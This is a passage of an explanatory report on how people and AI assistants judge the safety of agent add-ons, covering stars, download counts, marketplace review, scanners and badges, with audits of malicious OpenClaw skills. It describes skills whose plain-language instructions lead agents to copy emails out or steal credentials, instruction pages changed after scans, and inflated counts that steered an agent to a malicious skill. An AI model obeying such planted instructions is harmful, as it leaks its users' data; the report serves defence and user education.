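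The researchers then asked Gemini for a free connector to the retailer Walmart, and it suggested a malicious repository first. When they asked ChatGPT the same thing, it listed three options and recommended the same repository as the best place to start.

These demonstrations are weak evidence of how often this happens. Island, which sells a secure browser to companies worried about this problem, published two prompts and no failure rate. Both prompts asked for a free version of something obscure, for which there may be few genuine add-ons, so errors were probably more likely than in a search for a popular product. Newer models have since come out. In the runs Island describes, the assistants gave the user a link or instructions but did not install anything themselves.

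Still, the tests show that when a person hands the choice to an assistant, the assistant can use the same rule of thumb as a hurried person. If it checks only for the right name and a convincing description, it relies on two things the attacker wrote. The user then sees a confident answer and can't tell how little the assistant checked.

Several such recommendations together are also weak evidence. Island found more than 600 listings for the malicious repositories on public marketplaces and catalogues, some of which had copied the attacker's description word for word. Someone who comes across an add-on in a catalogue, a search result and a chatbot's answer may therefore have only one piece of evidence, because all three could come from the same text.

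But the refusals show that Claude Code did better than most lay users could when it inspected the files, so an agent told to examine an add-on before suggesting it may be a real improvement on a person with a search engine. How much of an improvement depends on how reliably the agent examines add-ons, and nobody has published that figure for lay users' agents. Agents may also make it harder to find out who made a bad choice. In two of the Sophos cases, a malicious package had run on a customer's computer, and the investigators could not establish whether a person or an agent had installed it.

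### Signs that a name or recommendation has misled

Many of the false pages had faults that a careful person could see without any training:

- **The address is not the maker's.** It may contain an extra word or a single extra letter, as in a second OpenClaw look-alike that OpenSourceMalware describes. The address in a search result is not enough to go by, because search engines often leave out part of it.
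- **The address is right, but somebody else wrote the page.** Shared conversations and custom chatbots are the examples so far. A name such as "Apple Support" on the page proves nothing.
- **The result is marked as sponsored.** Honest companies advertise too, so this is a reason to find the site another way, not proof of fraud.
- **The account has hardly any history.** The one behind the false OpenClaw installer had joined GitHub in September 2025 and done nothing in public until 30 January 2026.
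- **A skill needs another program from an unfamiliar site.** Some genuine skills need extra software, but the agent's official documentation should mention anything that claims to be part of the agent.
- **The skill's name ends in stray characters.** The 40 skills included "google-drivezqx" and four versions of "seo-optimizer", each with a different ending.
- **The instructions say to ignore a security warning.**

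This list leaves out requests to paste a command into the terminal, which security companies often warn against, because the real Claude Code and OpenClaw sites have made the same request. A lay user who treated it as proof of fraud would reject the genuine products too. The user needs to know whose page the command is on, and a beginner who can't tell should not run it.

Any one of these signs is a good reason to stop, but finding none of them is weaker evidence of safety, since the shared conversations had the right address and a valid security certificate. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* recommends avoiding sponsored links and typing the maker's address by hand, which would have kept people away from nearly all the false pages above. This works for an agent with a known maker, but many skills come from an account name that the person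 installing them doesn't recognize, and these have no official address to type.

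## Stars, downloads and ratings

A skill from an unknown account may still display a number that suggests other people approve of it. Technical users see these numbers on GitHub and in marketplaces, and lay users can see them in the news. In late January 2026, when OpenClaw was called Moltbot, the technology site The Stack reported that the project had 83,000 stars. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported more than 100,000. By May the count had passed 360,000, making OpenClaw the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to Pirch and colleagues.

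Those stars show that a great many people had heard of OpenClaw and liked the idea, but they are little evidence of how many had used it or what happened to those who did. Around the time OpenClaw reached 83,000 stars, its creator, Peter Steinberger, posted on X that "most non-techies should not install this".

### What each number counts

A GitHub star records that somebody pressed a button on a project's page. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) explains that some people press it to bookmark the project and others to show their followers that they approve. Neither group needs to have installed anything. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) examined 138 cases in which someone posted an AI project on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The average project gained 121 stars within a day and 289 within a week, too soon for most of the people who starred it to have learned much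 about its safety. Few people who star a project go on to follow it closely. One repository mentioned in *LifeSearch* (2026) had 99,065 stars but only about 813 subscribers, the people who ask GitHub to notify them of activity there. Stars also apply to a whole repository, so a skill stored inside a large project can be shown with that project's count.

A download count goes up each time a computer fetches a copy, even if the same person has fetched it before. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers, the programs behind many connectors. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers, from two public libraries that programmers install software from. A typical download in these figures is a programmer adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer often created for one job and then deleted. A programmer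 who sets up a new machine every morning could add a download each time.

The same figures miss much real use. They exclude copies that a company keeps on its own mirror, copies already saved on the computer, and remote servers, which need no download. They also exclude ready-made connectors that people add inside a chatbot such as Claude, which is probably how most lay users get one. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

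Totals are also hard to compare across dates. Monthly downloads of these servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so a total that was impressive at the start was ordinary by the end.

A rating averages the opinions of people who chose to leave one, and they can only rate what they noticed. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* describes some skills that had harmful code inside programs that otherwise worked. A satisfied user could have given such a skill five stars while an attacker was reading their files. Ratings are probably more useful for identifying an agent that does more than it was asked to, since someone whose emails have disappeared has reason to complain. They are unlikely to reveal that an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection until somebody attacks it and the owner finds out.

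### How far the numbers sway people

Borges and Valente found in 2018 that three in four developers say they consider a project's star count before using or contributing to it, according to *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026). That finding concerns ordinary software. For lay users of AI tools, the nearest evidence is still the small set of interviews in which most people said they had relied on popularity.

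*Social Proof is in the Pudding* tested the effect directly by changing the number of stars on GitHub projects, and its subtitle reports a "(Non)-Impact" on downloads. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because developers may look at the stars and then decide on other grounds, or notice only very large differences.

A count can also affect people who never look at it. Silverfort, which sells identity-security software, reports in *Hijacking trust* that skills with more downloads appeared higher in ClawHub's search results. A lay user who picks the first result is relying on popularity, whether or not they know what the number beside it means. This may be why changing a count seems to have had more effect on ClawHub than in the GitHub experiment, although nobody has compared the two directly.

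### Bought stars

Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, and some users trade them. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for such stars in the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars. Their program, StarScout, looked for two patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts.** The account starred one repository and did almost nothing else, with at most one further action, in the same repository on the same day. A real newcomer might do this too, so StarScout ignored repositories with fewer than 50 such stars.
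- **Accounts acting in lockstep.** StarScout searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository had received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. It is easy to imagine 25 strangers starring the same popular project in one month, but much harder to imagine the same crowd doing it for ten projects.

The two patterns matched about six million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories belonged to famous projects that had probably bought no stars, since fake accounts seem to star well-known projects as camouflage. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that had clearly benefited. Each needed at least one month in which it gained more than 50 suspected stars and these made up more than half of its new stars. Suspected stars also had to make up more than a tenth of all its stars. That left 3.81 million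 suspected stars, given to 18,617 repositories by about 301,000 accounts.

Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, so the researchers checked their results indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57.07% and 3.54%. This is good evidence that StarScout finds bad repositories, but weaker evidence that any single repository it flags is bad. Even if it were right 99% of the time, it would wrongly flag about 180 projects, as He and colleagues point out.

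Most of these repositories had been deleted, so the researchers could judge them only by their names. Common words in the names included "free", "crack", "adobe", "bot", "wallet", "cheat" and "roblox". From these, He and colleagues infer that most of the deleted repositories were malware posing as pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. The names also suggest that many of the intended victims were not programmers. In one repository the researchers could inspect, 109 of the 111 stars were probably fake, and code presented as a blockchain application stole cryptocurrency.

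The researchers hand-sorted a sample of the 1,783 repositories that were still online. Excluding projects that had reached GitHub's Trending page or a software library, 31.1% were spam or phishing. AI projects were the largest non-malicious group, at 16.6% of the whole sample, and many were academic papers or start-up products. An AI project with bought stars may therefore be harmless, and its owner may have bought them to impress investors.

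Suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated on repositories that were just becoming popular. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars were linked to suspected fake-star campaigns. A sudden rise in stars on a new project is therefore much weaker evidence of real popularity than the overall 1% suggests.

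Fake stars attracted few real ones. He et al. modelled each repository month by month and found that 1% more real stars in one month was associated with 0.36% more real stars in the next. An increase of 1% in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more in the second month, after which the association was slightly negative (−0.04%). By these estimates, a project that bought twice as many fake stars would gain about 5% more real ones the following month.

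The model cannot establish that buying stars caused the later decline, since an owner who buys stars may also neglect the project, and that neglect could be the cause. The decline would hardly deter a thief, because it takes more than two months to appear and 83.90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days. The study measured whether bought stars brought more stars, so it does not show how many people downloaded the malware.

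### Stars on agent projects

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) looked for suspicious stars on software for building agents. Langflow had the highest share, with 40,547 of its 146,655 stars (27.7%) flagged as anomalous. Nearly all the flagged stars came from accounts created on the day they starred the project.

That may be a sign of fraud, but a tool that attracts beginners would produce the same pattern if people opened a GitHub account after hearing about it. The study acknowledges that a genuine craze can look like a paid campaign. It treats 50 or more stars in an hour as a possible sign of coordination, because ordinary interest rarely keeps up that rate. OpenClaw averaged more than 80 stars an hour over its first six months, so a test that works for most software would flag it too. The public figures alone can't show whether any of its stars were bought.

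A lay user has no practical way to run such tests. Even researchers with the full record can only list suspected fakes. Genuine and fake popularity look most alike when an agent is growing fast.

### Inflated downloads on ClawHub

On ClawHub, downloads were easier to fake than stars, even though a download is supposed to record that somebody fetched the software. Jamieson O'Reilly, who then ran the security company Dvuln and now works on OpenClaw's security, showed this in January 2026. O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and raised its download count to more than 4,000. O'Reilly told The Stack that ClawHub had "no rate limiting, no validation", and did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly.

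The false count took the skill to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries then downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment. When they used it, according to 404 Media, it displayed a message saying they had just been hacked, "harmlessly". A real attacker could have taken their passwords.

O'Reilly's explanation was that users "see a high download count and assume popularity equals safety". This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because O'Reilly did not ask the developers why they had chosen the skill and had no identical skill with a low count for comparison. Some may have clicked on whatever was at the top, or found the name funny.

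A later summary by MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, also repeats the false number. It describes the skill as "achieving 4,000+ downloads within a single hour", which a reader could easily take to mean 4,000 installations.

By March, ClawHub had begun to limit how often anyone could download, and it ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user within an hour. Repeats after an hour still counted, so even a total made up of genuine downloads included some people several times. Silverfort got around these limits and gave its own skill more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill posed as a link to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar, and also sent the user's name and network domain to the researchers. It rose to first place in its category within minutes, and over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including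 at several public companies.

Those 3,900 runs are firmer evidence than a download count, because each one sent a signal from a working installation. But 3,900 runs does not mean 3,900 people, since one agent checking a calendar every hour could account for dozens a day. As in O'Reilly's case, there was no comparison skill. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and the OpenClaw team fixed it in under 24 hours.

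Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to pick a skill for managing email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the malicious one and explained that this skill had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. The test involved one agent and apparently one request, but it shows that an inflated count can mislead an agent as well as a person.

Genuinely malicious skills have had high counts too. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes one named "clawhub", after the marketplace, that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher identified it on 2 February. ClawHub removed it the next day. Both counting flaws could probably be exploited around that time, so the 7,743 downloads could be mostly real or mostly fake. Either way, the count made the skill look popular.

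### Whether popular software is safer

Popular projects may be safer because more people look for flaws in them and their makers have more to lose. Stein's data offers some support. Servers published by registered companies provided 8,469 of the 177,436 tools, about 5%, but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A heavily downloaded connector is therefore fairly likely to come from a registered company. But someone who already knows that the maker is a company such as Stripe or GitHub learns little more from the download count.

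In the same data, general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of the downloads. The most popular add-ons are thus more likely than average to give an agent broad capabilities. Even if they are less likely to be malicious, a mistake or a successful prompt injection can do more damage through them.

OpenClaw is the clearest example of a popular agent with serious security flaws. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 entries for it in the public catalogue of known software flaws, five of them critical and 41 of high severity, while it was climbing to 360,000 stars. A high star count therefore doesn't rule out serious flaws. But the count of flaws isn't evidence that OpenClaw was less secure than its lesser-known rivals, because more flaws are found when more people look for them, and an agent nobody has examined will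 have none on record.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, each the most-starred of its kind, and several of the agents' protections failed in practice. All four agents enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the part that handles incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part could get past the limits. The researchers did not test any agents with few stars, which may well have had the same weakness.

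The developer blog Rotifer found that 17 of the 50 most popular skills on ClawHub carried a "Suspicious" flag. It also found that the first and third most downloaded skills, with 311,000 and 170,900 downloads, were no longer available through ClawHub's download service. A flag is far from proof that a skill is malicious. Rotifer scanned only the top 50, so its results don't show whether popular skills are flagged less often than unpopular ones.

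Nobody seems to have measured whether more popular agents and skills are safer to install. The available evidence suggests that popularity is a moderate guide to whether a known company made the product, but a poor guide to how the product will behave under attack.

### What a high count does to the odds

Koi Security audited ClawHub in early 2026 and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a skill with a high download count is malicious depends on that base rate and on the shares of safe and malicious skills that have such a count. Nobody has published those shares, so any estimate has to assume them.

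If 60% of safe skills and 30% of malicious ones have a high count, that makes about 1,510 safe skills and 102 malicious ones. A high count then cuts the chance that the user's skill is malicious roughly in half, to 102 ÷ 1,612, or about 6.3%. If attackers inflate their numbers just enough that 60% of malicious skills also have a high count, the risk stays at 11.9%. If attackers pursue high counts more than honest publishers do, so that 90% of malicious skills have one, 307 of the 1,817 skills with a high count are malicious, and the risk rises to about 16.9%.

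The starting rate matters just as much, and it describes one marketplace at one date. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of OpenClaw skills, classified 49 of 2,556 (1.9%) as likely to be malicious. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub has screened new skills since those early findings, so the current rate may differ from 11.9%. The table applies the same three assumptions to both audits.

| Safe skills with a high count | Malicious skills with a high count | Likelihood ratio | Risk, starting from 11.9% | Risk, starting from 1.9% |
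|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 16.9% | 2.8% |

A skill's estimated risk depends far more on which audit's rate is used than on its download count. Even under the most favourable assumption, a popular skill at the first audit's rate is about three times as risky as an average skill at the second's.

What a low count indicates also depends on what attackers do. Under the first assumption, a skill with a low count has about a 19% chance of being malicious, so avoiding unpopular skills makes sense. Under the third, the chance is only about 3%, and the unpopular skill is the safer choice. Counts on ClawHub were very easy to inflate in early 2026, so the first assumption was hard to rely on then. It becomes more reasonable as counts get harder to fake.

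### What a long record is worth

The best case for popularity rests on complaints. If many real people use an agent for a long time, some of them will notice when it does harm, and a few will say so in public. Let *p* be the chance that any one user notices a problem and reports it, and *n* the number of real users. If they act independently, then:

**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

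If one user in a thousand would notice and report a theft, the chance that anybody has reported it is about 10% with 100 users and 95% with 3,000. A large, genuine user base with no serious complaints is therefore evidence of safety, even when each user is careless. Fake users add no evidence because they never complain. Even a large number of real users provides little evidence if almost none of them would notice and report a theft, as may be the case with software that silently copies passwords.

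The findings of He and colleagues fit this argument. More than four in five repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a user who ignored anything less than a few months old would have avoided most of them. The repository with 109 probably fake stars also had a public discussion, apparently started by a victim, that warned of hidden malware. Few of the projects with bought stars had found real use. Of 738 software packages linked to them, about 70% were not used by any other package in the public libraries.

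A long record covers only the versions people have already used. An attacker who takes over an established publisher's account, as happened with Axios, also gets its whole history. O'Reilly made the same point to 404 Media about developers who have built up stars and downloads over years. A record is also a better guide for someone who will use the agent the way everyone else does. If thousands of people are happy with how an agent sorts their photos, that is little evidence that it is safe to connect to a bank account.

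O'Reilly advised checking when a skill was last updated, who maintains it and what files it includes before installing it, however popular it is. A lay user can check the first two. They can also look for ordinary signs of use, such as questions from strangers and answers from the maker spread over several months. He et al. found that the accounts behind bought stars rarely produced such activity, which took more effort to fake than a star. Their data ends in 2024, though, and language models have probably made a convincing page of questions and answers much easier to produce since then.

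## A place in a store, a badge or a clean scan

People who find a skill in a marketplace may assume that somebody checked it before it was listed. Official advice encourages this assumption. The FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors’ Deployment of Telegram C2*, a notice about malware that targets Iranian dissidents and journalists, recommends downloading software only from trusted sources, "such as official app stores or vendor websites". This is good advice for phones, but its value for agents depends on what the marketplace checks, and some marketplaces check very little.

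### What phone users thought stores checked

Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) interviewed 20 Android users in two American cities for *A Conundrum of Permissions*. The users knew little about the security risks of apps and believed that app stores tested apps and rejected bad ones. Google did not then approve Android apps before listing them, and it announced its automatic malware scanner only in February 2012. Its screening later came closer to what the users believed.

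Mylonas, Kastania and Gritzalis (2013) surveyed 458 smartphone users for *Delegate the Smartphone User?*. They too found that users generally trusted official stores, and that they paid little attention to security when choosing and installing apps. The two findings may be connected, since someone who thinks the store has already checked an app has little reason to check it again.

Both studies are more than ten years old and concern ordinary apps. No published study appears to have asked lay users what they think an agent marketplace checks. Snyk's technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) claims that users trust the marketplace and install skills without scrutiny, but Snyk did not measure this. It is plausible that people bring the habit over from their phones. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent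 Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, those who install skills are often ordinary employees, not developers.

### What stores check now

Apple says in its App Review Guidelines that experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware. Google reviews apps before they appear on Google Play, and its Play Protect service keeps scanning apps on people's phones. The Chrome Web Store uses both automated and human review for browser extensions.

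All three stores also limit what a product can download after review. Apple bars apps from downloading code that changes their features, Google Play bars apps from downloading executable code from outside the store, and the Chrome Web Store requires an extension's code to be in the package its developer submitted. These rules don't prevent all cheating, but they keep what the user runs fairly close to what the reviewer saw. A similar rule is much harder to write for skills, because an agent can read more instructions on any web page a skill mentions.

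Anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old can publish on ClawHub without prior human approval. Under OpenClaw's current rules, *Security + Moderation*, public listings are subject to scans, user reports and moderation. Staff may review cases that look unsafe or abusive, but a skill that the scanner rates harmless can reach the public without anyone having read it. The rules also advise people to "install only content you understand and trust". A developer may be able to follow that advice, but lay users mostly can't, and they probably came to the marketplace hoping that somebody else had understood the content.

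Other marketplaces do less. The registry that Saha and Hemanth (2026) built and describe in *Skilldex* stores only a description of each skill and a link to its files on GitHub. Any GitHub user can publish there, and no warning or low score prevents an installation. They chose this to respect users' autonomy. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that many sites for sharing skills have no automated security scanning.

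### The malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of them were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation. Each told the user to install another program before the skill would work, and that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools, but a lay user could easily have wanted one of the 57 that offered help with YouTube videos or the 17 that offered to connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services.

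Two of the six skills outside the campaign contained what looked like a working search tool for a betting market, with a hidden function that gave the attacker control of the computer. Another looked like a weather tool but sent off the file where the agent keeps its passwords.

By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. That was more than double the earlier number, but a smaller share of the marketplace. The new malicious skills included fake security scanners, so someone following the advice to install a scanner from the marketplace could install one of these. Koi offers its own scanner there, so it had something to gain from the alarm.

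Other audits reached very different figures:

| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 sent to VirusTotal | 6,637 | 18.5% |

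Part of the difference comes from definitions. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) counted 76 confirmed malicious payloads, but found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, or about 530. Many of those are presumably careless work. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also distinguishes skills with sloppy security from skills designed to do harm. An audit that counts both will report a much higher number.

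The rate also depends on when an audit is done, because one attacker can account for almost all the malicious skills found. Most of the 11.9% in Koi's first audit came from a single campaign. Without it, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%. Koi and VirusTotal were probably describing many of the same skills, since the 314 that VirusTotal traced to a single ClawHub account delivered the same malware files that Koi lists.

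The October figure comes from VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). It doesn't show that 18.5% of the skills in stores are malicious, because people may be more likely to submit a skill they already suspect. Of the 6,637 malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions that would lead the agent to do something harmful. A program that searches for known viruses would find nothing in these skills. For example, an add-on for writing sales emails included an instruction to copy every message to an outside address.

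VirusTotal found concealed instructions in only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%. In the rest, a careful reader could have seen the harmful instruction, though the wording often made it look routine. This helps technical users and scanners that can interpret text more than it helps lay users. Few lay users will open the file, and those who do must recognise the harmful step among many unfamiliar ones.

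### The scanning that followed

ClawHub responded to the February findings by having VirusTotal scan its skills. IT Digest describes how the system worked at launch. The scanner used a language model to examine the whole skill, including its instructions. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" verdict, showed a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning one layer of defence and warned that it was "not a silver bullet".

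Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes four kinds of check in place by April. One program searched the code for known dangerous patterns, and another looked for signs of prompt injection. A language model assessed the skill's description, instructions and requested permissions, and VirusTotal scanned for known viruses. Tencent considered these checks effective against crude attacks like ClawHavoc, in which the harmful command is written openly in the documentation.

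Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them posed as financial trading assistants and installed a password stealer. They used the same fake-requirement trick as the original campaign, but with new servers. ClawHub's audit gave one of the two a "Pass" until mid-May.

Two other skills stole no passwords. One presented itself as an adviser on banks, brokers and money transfers, and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without touching the installed skill. A lay user who asked this skill for a good savings account would have received what looked like neutral advice. It is hard to say what a malware scanner should have flagged, because skills are meant to follow their publisher's instructions, and these instructions were about which bank to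 recommend. The other skill drew agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency at the expense of later buyers.

OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chip company NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 did not try to count every malicious skill, so comparing its five with Koi's 341 doesn't show how well the scanning worked.

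### AIR's test of the cues

On 22 June 2026, the security firm AIR published an experiment that combined several cues in one skill. The skill, "brand-landingpage", offered to build a web page for the user's business with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The Hacker News reports that AIR aimed it at non-technical users, so this is one of the few cases where the people exposed were probably lay users.

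AIR first asked the owners of a popular skill collection on GitHub to include its skill, and they accepted after a few days. The collection had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and the new skill inherited those stars. AIR then ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, another marketplace, and all of them rated it safe. Finally, it advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

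By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It collected the user's email address and did nothing else.

The package itself contained nothing harmful, but it sent the agent to an outside page for part of its instructions, and AIR controlled that page. The page was also harmless during the scans. AIR changed it only after many people had installed the skill. The scans were in one sense correct, because they checked whether the package was dangerous that day, but users needed to know whether it would still be safe when their agents ran it.

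A scan checks a package at one moment. Afterwards, the publisher can release a new version, as attackers did with the cloned skills described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, or a page the skill depends on can change. ClawHub's daily scans can catch a new version or a newly recognised virus. They are much less help with a page that somebody else controls, unless the scanner also follows links and happens to check at the right time.

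The 26,000 figure and the claim that AIR could have taken full control of the agents both come from AIR, which sells protection against this problem and was about to launch its own managed marketplace. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked parts of the story against the public record on GitHub and found the request to add the skill and the owners' review of it. The file was still online in September, three months after AIR had explained what it was.

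The experiment shows convincingly that a scanner checking only the package would miss the change. It is much weaker evidence of how people choose, because AIR, like O'Reilly and Silverfort, used no comparison skill. Some people may have looked at the stars, while others may simply have clicked on an advertisement for a free web page. Still, if a marketer had checked every available cue, each would have wrongly suggested that the skill was safe.

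### Scanners that disagree and raise false alarms

Scanners mostly disagree about which skills are unsafe, so they can't all be reliable. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. Some disagreement is expected, because one scanner may look for password theft and another for excessive permissions. But a person who sees a single warning can't tell whether the other six scanners missed a real problem or the warning is a false alarm.

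Several clean scans can also mislead. In November 2026 AIR reported fake "improved" copies of popular coding skills that installed a password stealer on Windows. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, dates the start of the campaign to July. *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that one of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh with three separate security audits marked "PASS". If all three scanners examine the same files in similar ways, the second and third passes add little evidence that the skill is safe.

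False alarms are very common in the few tests that report them. Workloft, a small firm that runs its own agents, tried NVIDIA's SkillSpector twice. In September, Churchill found that it advised against installing 15 of the firm's 53 skills (*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, 2026). Nearly all of the 15 were official plugins from the company that made the agent. In November, Alfred and Bob ran it on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files (*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, 2026). They read all 276 high or critical findings and judged that 269 were wrong and none was malicious. Some of the flagged files were safeguards that quoted an attack and told the agent to ignore it.

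The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Workloft had written as a test. With that figure and the September one, it is possible to estimate roughly what a scan is worth. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 skills are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of these flags 45 and passes 5. If it also rejects 28% of safe skills, as it did in September (15 of 53), it flags about 269 of the 950 safe ones and passes 681. The chance that a skill is malicious is then:

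- **after a clean scan:** 5 ÷ 686, or about 0.7%, down from 5%;
- **after a warning:** 45 ÷ 314, or about 14%.

On these numbers, a clean scan makes a skill less likely to be malicious, and most warnings are false. But Workloft's planted skills did not come from attackers who had first tested their work against the scanner. The security company Trail of Bits has shown that a persistent attacker can get past ClawHub's detector and several other scanners. If the scanner catches only 30% of malicious skills, 35 of them pass. The chance that a skill with a clean scan is malicious would then be 35 ÷ 716, or 4.9%, so the user would learn almost nothing from the scan.

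The true value is probably between these two cases, closer to the first for careless attackers and to the second for skilled ones. The estimate is also rough because Workloft tested different collections in September and November and switched off the scanner's optional language model. Most of the skills were also developers' tools, which tend to contain commands that look dangerous.

Frequent false alarms will probably lead users to ignore the "Suspicious" label, which Rotifer found on about a third of ClawHub's most popular skills. The scan's explanations may not help lay users either. The scan page for ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guide*, a package for people who maintain the marketplace, includes a warning about "broad local authority unless invoked with its safer opt-out flags". That wording is precise and useful to maintainers, but a beginner who found something similar on a calendar skill would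 have to guess what it meant.

### What a badge certifies

Most badges certify who published something or that it meets a store's rules. The words on them suggest more than that, and the same word can mean different things in different stores.

In Skilldex, "verified" means that Anthropic published the skill. Saha and Hemanth assign the label by hand and offer other publishers no way to earn it, because they expect star ratings and promotion tiers to lose their meaning over time. This makes the badge hard to fake, but it tells users little more than who published the skill.

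Skilldex also scores each skill's format from 0 to 100, and a lay user could easily take this score for a safety rating. A skill gets 25 points if a computer can read its header, 10 if its description has at least 30 words and 15 if its main file has no more than 500 lines. None of the eight checks tests for harmful instructions, so a well-formatted malicious skill could score 100. Saha and Hemanth say that the score doesn't measure quality, and they display a disclaimer beside it.

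The table compares some of these labels with two from the Chrome Web Store and one from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

| Label | Where it appears | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Skilldex | Anthropic published the skill |
| Format score | Skilldex | The files follow Anthropic's layout rules |
| Pass | skills.sh | One scanner found no serious problem in one version on one date |
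| Established Publisher | Chrome Web Store | Google has confirmed the publisher's identity and record of following its rules |
| Featured | Chrome Web Store | The extension meets Google's standards for technical practice and design |
| Recommended | Firefox add-ons | Mozilla's staff have reviewed the extension for security |

Mozilla's badge comes closest to what people probably think a badge means, but it covers only a small, hand-picked group of extensions. Mozilla warns users in the Firefox store that it does not actively monitor the security of most of the others.

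A label also applies to only one copy of a skill. On skills.sh's *virustotal-automation* (2026) page, the software-security company Socket gave the skill a "Pass" on 16 February. Six weeks later, Socket gave a "Warn" to a skill of the same name from a different GitHub account. According to skills.sh, the second skill was described as needing no access keys but sent users' logins through an outside company. The two copies may differ, or Socket may have become stricter. Someone who remembered only that "virustotal-automation" had passed could install the copy that got the warning.

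Any publisher can also claim that a skill has been audited. One malicious skill in VirusTotal's collection claimed in its own text that a security firm had audited it and found no malicious content. The claim was meant to influence automated reviewers, but a person might believe it too. A badge is useful only if the store displays it outside the part of the page that the publisher writes.

### What review achieves

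Review makes mass attacks harder. Nearly all of the first 341 malicious skills used the same trick, so a scanner that recognised it could have removed most of them at once. An attacker who has to invent a new approach for every few skills will reach fewer people. This is probably the main benefit of ClawHub's scanning, though nobody has published a comparison of the marketplace before and after scanning began.

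A store also gives people somewhere to report a problem and an operator who can act on the report. OpenClaw can hide a listing while staff investigate and restore it if the alarm was false. It tells users not to install a release during the review, which is advice a lay user can follow without understanding the cause.

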